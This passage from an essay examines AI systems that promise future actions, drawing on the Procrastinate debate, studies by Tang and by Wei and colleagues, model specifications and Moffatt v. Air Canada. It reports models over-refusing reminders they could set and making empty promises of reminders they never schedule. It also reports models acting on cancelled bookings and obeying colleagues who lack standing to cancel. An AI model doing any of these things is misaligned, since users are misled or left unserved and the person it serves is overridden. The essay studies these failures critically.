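Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first adds a few plain facts to the model's instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second, a *capability card*, adds orders. A model with a scheduler must call it now if the user wants something done later, must never promise a later action it hasn't scheduled, and must say so plainly if no tool can do what the user asks. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail.

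| | No tools: failures | Scheduler: failures | Scheduler: over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| State the facts | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Capability card | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 8% |

The over-refusal column gives the share of requests the system could have served but declined. A system with no tools can't over-refuse these requests, because it can't serve any of them.

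Stating the facts has almost no downside, and it prevents nearly half of the failures when models have no tools. It doesn't help when they have a scheduler, because knowing that they can't act between messages doesn't prompt them to use the tool that would act for them. The card is stricter, and with a scheduler it leads models to turn down requests for reminders they could have set.

The card is a poor choice for a system with a scheduler, but the two rates obscure this because they have different denominators. The failure rate covers all 293 requests, while the over-refusal rate covers only the 193 that a scheduler can serve. Per hundred requests, the card removes about 4.4 failures and adds about 5.8 needless refusals. With the values used for Procrastinate's review (100 for a kept promise, 60 for a refusal and 0 for a broken promise), turning 4.4 failures into refusals gains 264 points,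 and turning 5.8 kept promises into refusals loses 232. Rewriting replies gains about 750 points on the same scale and loses at most about 20.

Rewriting looks much better, but its figures overstate its success because the same checker picks the replies to rewrite and scores the results. Any failure the checker misses is neither corrected nor counted. Rewriting also doesn't change the model's tool calls. If the model wrote "I'll remind you at nine" without calling the scheduler, the new reply will be honest, but the user still won't get a reminder. None of the three remedies got the models to make the missing calls more reliably. A guard that sent the model back to make the call might do better, though Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

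### "Remind me at nine"

The philosophers who disagree about Procrastinate weren't writing about chatbots, so the verdicts that follow are extrapolated from their views.

Suppose a user writes "Remind me at nine" to a system with no scheduler. Actualists and possibilists agree here that the system shouldn't promise to do it. No course of action open to the system includes a reminder at nine, and if it says "I'll remind you", the user will set no alarm and miss the appointment. A probabilist would agree, because the chance of success is zero. Marušić's defence of promising against the evidence doesn't apply, because it covers only acts that are up to the promisor. The system should say that it can't send the reminder and suggest setting an alarm on the user's phone.

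The system may not know that it has no scheduler, but if its instructions list no such tool, it has good evidence that it can't act later. Even if it thought it had a fair chance of being able to send the reminder, it would do better to say "I may not be able to reach you later, so please set an alarm," because an alarm takes the user ten seconds to set. If the system sincerely promised the reminder anyway, the developer would be mostly responsible for the mistake, since one sentence in the instructions could have prevented it.

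If the system does have a scheduler, it can ensure the reminder is sent by calling the scheduler before it replies. Securitists therefore count the reminder among its options, and possibilists think it should make the call because doing so is part of the best course of action. A simple actualist also prefers calling the scheduler and confirming the reminder to anything else the system could do in that turn.

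An AI system that says "I'll remind you at nine" without making the tool call to schedule the reminder repeats Procrastinate's mistake. It is worse in one way, because Procrastinate still has a week in which she could write, while a system that has finished its turn won't run again unless the user writes or a scheduled task comes due, so it may have no later chance to set the reminder.

If the system calls the tool before replying, it doesn't need to promise anything and can just report, "Your reminder is set for nine." In Tang and colleagues' study, most replies that came with the right call contained no promise. Such a report is also easier to check than a promise, because anyone with access to the log can look for the call.

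The tool call still has to be correct. In the study, it is always ten on a Thursday morning, so "nine" could mean tonight or tomorrow morning. Tang and colleagues check only that the system used a suitable tool, not that it entered the right time. GPT-6.1 Sol often asked a question before acting, but if the user has already put the phone away, the question may go unanswered and no reminder will be set. The system could instead set the reminder for nine tonight and add "Tell me if you meant tomorrow morning." The user can then correct a wrong guess, and if the guess was right, the reminder is already set.

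Some tools guarantee less than others. In the study, one tool sends the user a fixed message at a set time, which is like handing the student's paper to a reliable colleague. Another starts the system at a set time and has it do a piece of work. If the user asks for a summary tomorrow morning, calling the second tool ensures that a later run will *start* on the summary, but that run may still do it badly.

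### A long job that works 85 percent of the time

Suppose a shopkeeper asks the system to move her customer records to a new database overnight and have the database working by nine. The system has a scheduler and a record of a hundred similar jobs. It finished 85 of them. Five failed because an outside service went down, and in the other ten it stopped early although nothing prevented it from finishing.

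The views agreed about the reminder because the chance of success was either zero or close to one, but they disagree here. By the formulas worked out for Procrastinate's review, declining is worth 60, promising with a warning is worth 50 + 40*p*, and promising outright is worth 120*p* − 20, counting the extra damage from breaking the promise.

| View | Chance it uses | Outright promise | Promise with a warning | What to say |
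|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective possibilism | 95% | 94 | 88 | Promise outright |
| Probabilism | 85% | 82 | 84 | Warn her |
| Securitism, if a restart can be scheduled | 94% | 92.8 | 87.6 | Schedule it, then promise outright |
| Securitism, if nothing would help | 85% | 82 | 84 | Warn her |

A possibilist such as Zimmerman leaves out the ten early stops, whereas a probabilist counts them. The securitist first asks whether the system can do anything now about the early stops. In the third row, the system schedules a second task to restart any unfinished job at three in the morning, which rescues nine of the ten. Hybridists would say the system morally ought to promise outright and practically ought to give the warning.

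The first two rows differ only if stopping early counts as a free choice. Someone who doubts that language models choose anything can be a possibilist about professors and still count all fifteen failures as bad luck when a model makes the promise.

The difference between a warning and an outright promise is also small here, and the system can do something more useful than either. It can keep the old database in place, schedule a reminder for eight o'clock, and reply: "I've scheduled the move for midnight. About one job in seven like this fails, so the old database will stay in place, and you'll get a reminder at eight to check before you open." The reminder must not depend on the move, because a job that stops early can't report that it stopped.

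Very little is lost by replying this way, because the shopkeeper learns the odds and the system has already arranged the parts she most needs to rely on. A possibilist may complain that the reply excuses the system too easily for the ten jobs it could have finished but didn't. That is a fair complaint to make to the developer, but it doesn't help the shopkeeper decide whether to open at nine.

### What developers ask of their models

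OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Another value, care, includes "doing work people can rely on".

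These values rule out an empty commitment, since a model that says it will send a reminder when it can't isn't truthful about what it does. They give less guidance on the overnight job. Being truthful about uncertainty favours telling the shopkeeper the odds, while doing reliable work favours scheduling the restart before saying anything. Neither value settles when the chance of failure is small enough not to mention.

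Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the language of promises. Its standards for a conscientious professional include doing what you say you'll do and being honest about what you did and didn't do. Under the constitution, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, as the student can when Procrastinate says no.

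Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that OpenAI's document mostly gives rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. The capability card resembles the first approach, and a person who hates to let others down resembles the second. A rule like "never promise a later action you have not scheduled" is easy to check, but models that followed the card also refused to set reminders they could have set. Good character might avoid that mistake, but it is much harder to test for.

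Both documents describe a developer's aims. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out, OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A business therefore can't substitute the published rules for testing its own system with its own tools.

### Who answers for the promise?

Putting a model in a customer-service role invites promises that other people will act. When Tang and colleagues' small models played a support agent for an energy company and had no tools, they failed in 30.6 percent of replies, less often than as a general assistant. But 27.3 percent of their commitments were promises that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3 percent for the general assistant. A customer who reads "Someone will call you back today" will reasonably think the statement comes from the company.

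*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, shows how the law can treat this. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give such reductions after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused his application.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that the customer didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars, the difference between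 what he had paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot's statements were accurate, and the customer had relied on them and lost money. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a promise. The finding fits a view of promising on which the harm comes from inviting reliance, whoever or whatever is speaking. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is a less direct guide to cases where an AI system attempts a job and fails, because it concerned a false statement of the airline's policy.

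A standard of reasonable care would still distinguish the cases above quite well. A company that lets its chatbot say "A colleague will call you" without giving it any way to reach the staff could have found the problem in an afternoon of testing. A company that measured a 15 percent failure rate and had the system tell the shopkeeper about it has taken much more care, even if the move fails.

### Who can call it off?

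A promisee can release a promisor from a promise, but an AI system that serves a whole team will often hear from people who aren't the promisee. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study a shared workplace assistant that has told Alice it will book a meeting room for Friday once the agenda is final. Her colleague Bob then tells it not to book the room. They hold that the only people with standing to release the assistant are Alice, anyone she has named to decide for her, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Bob's rank doesn't matter. If he reports that Alice no longer wants the room, the assistant should ask her, and if he says the room is closed on Friday, it should check whether that's true.

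An assistant can therefore go wrong by dropping the booking on Bob's word, or by making it after Alice has cancelled. Wei and colleagues measured both mistakes, because an assistant could avoid the first by never dropping anything and the second by always doing so. They wrote 1,440 scripted conversations about eight kinds of task and tested six models on them.

The smaller models tended to ignore Alice. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room, or did the equivalent, in 69 percent of runs after she had directly cancelled. It acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the agenda became final a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but when a colleague like Bob told it to drop the task, it did so in 89 percent of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 percent. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67 percent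 of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 percent.

Some models also dropped tasks that nobody had cancelled (Llama 3.1 did so in up to 64 percent of runs), so a dropped task doesn't always mean that the model obeyed the wrong person. The conversations were synthetic, with Alice's answers written in advance.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models a paragraph stating who may cancel. The larger models began to check with Alice, and GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct runs rose from 50 to 81 percent. The paragraph didn't stop the smaller models from ignoring her, and neither did a note listing each open promise and the person it was made to. Three models did worse with the note, because it still listed the booking as open after Alice had cancelled. They needed a record of whether the promise was still in force.

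The researchers also had five of the models keep such a record themselves. The record alone made four of them almost never act on cancelled promises, but all five recorded Bob's cancellations as if they were valid in 42 to 85 percent of runs. With both the record and the paragraph about who may cancel, GPT-6 Luna was fully correct in 83 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent with the paragraph alone.

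In a related passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Model Spec warns models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that guesses Alice won't need the room should ask her, even if it is probably right.

Wei and colleagues' rule gives a lot of power to the operator, whose policy can authorise other people to cancel. In an office this seems reasonable. Alice asked for the room as part of her job, and her employer may decide that managers can cancel bookings. But suppose the operator is an airline, and its chatbot has promised a customer a refund. If the airline is the promisor, a policy that lets its staff cancel the refund would let the airline release itself from its promise, which no promisor can do. The staff could still ask the customer to agree to the cancellation.
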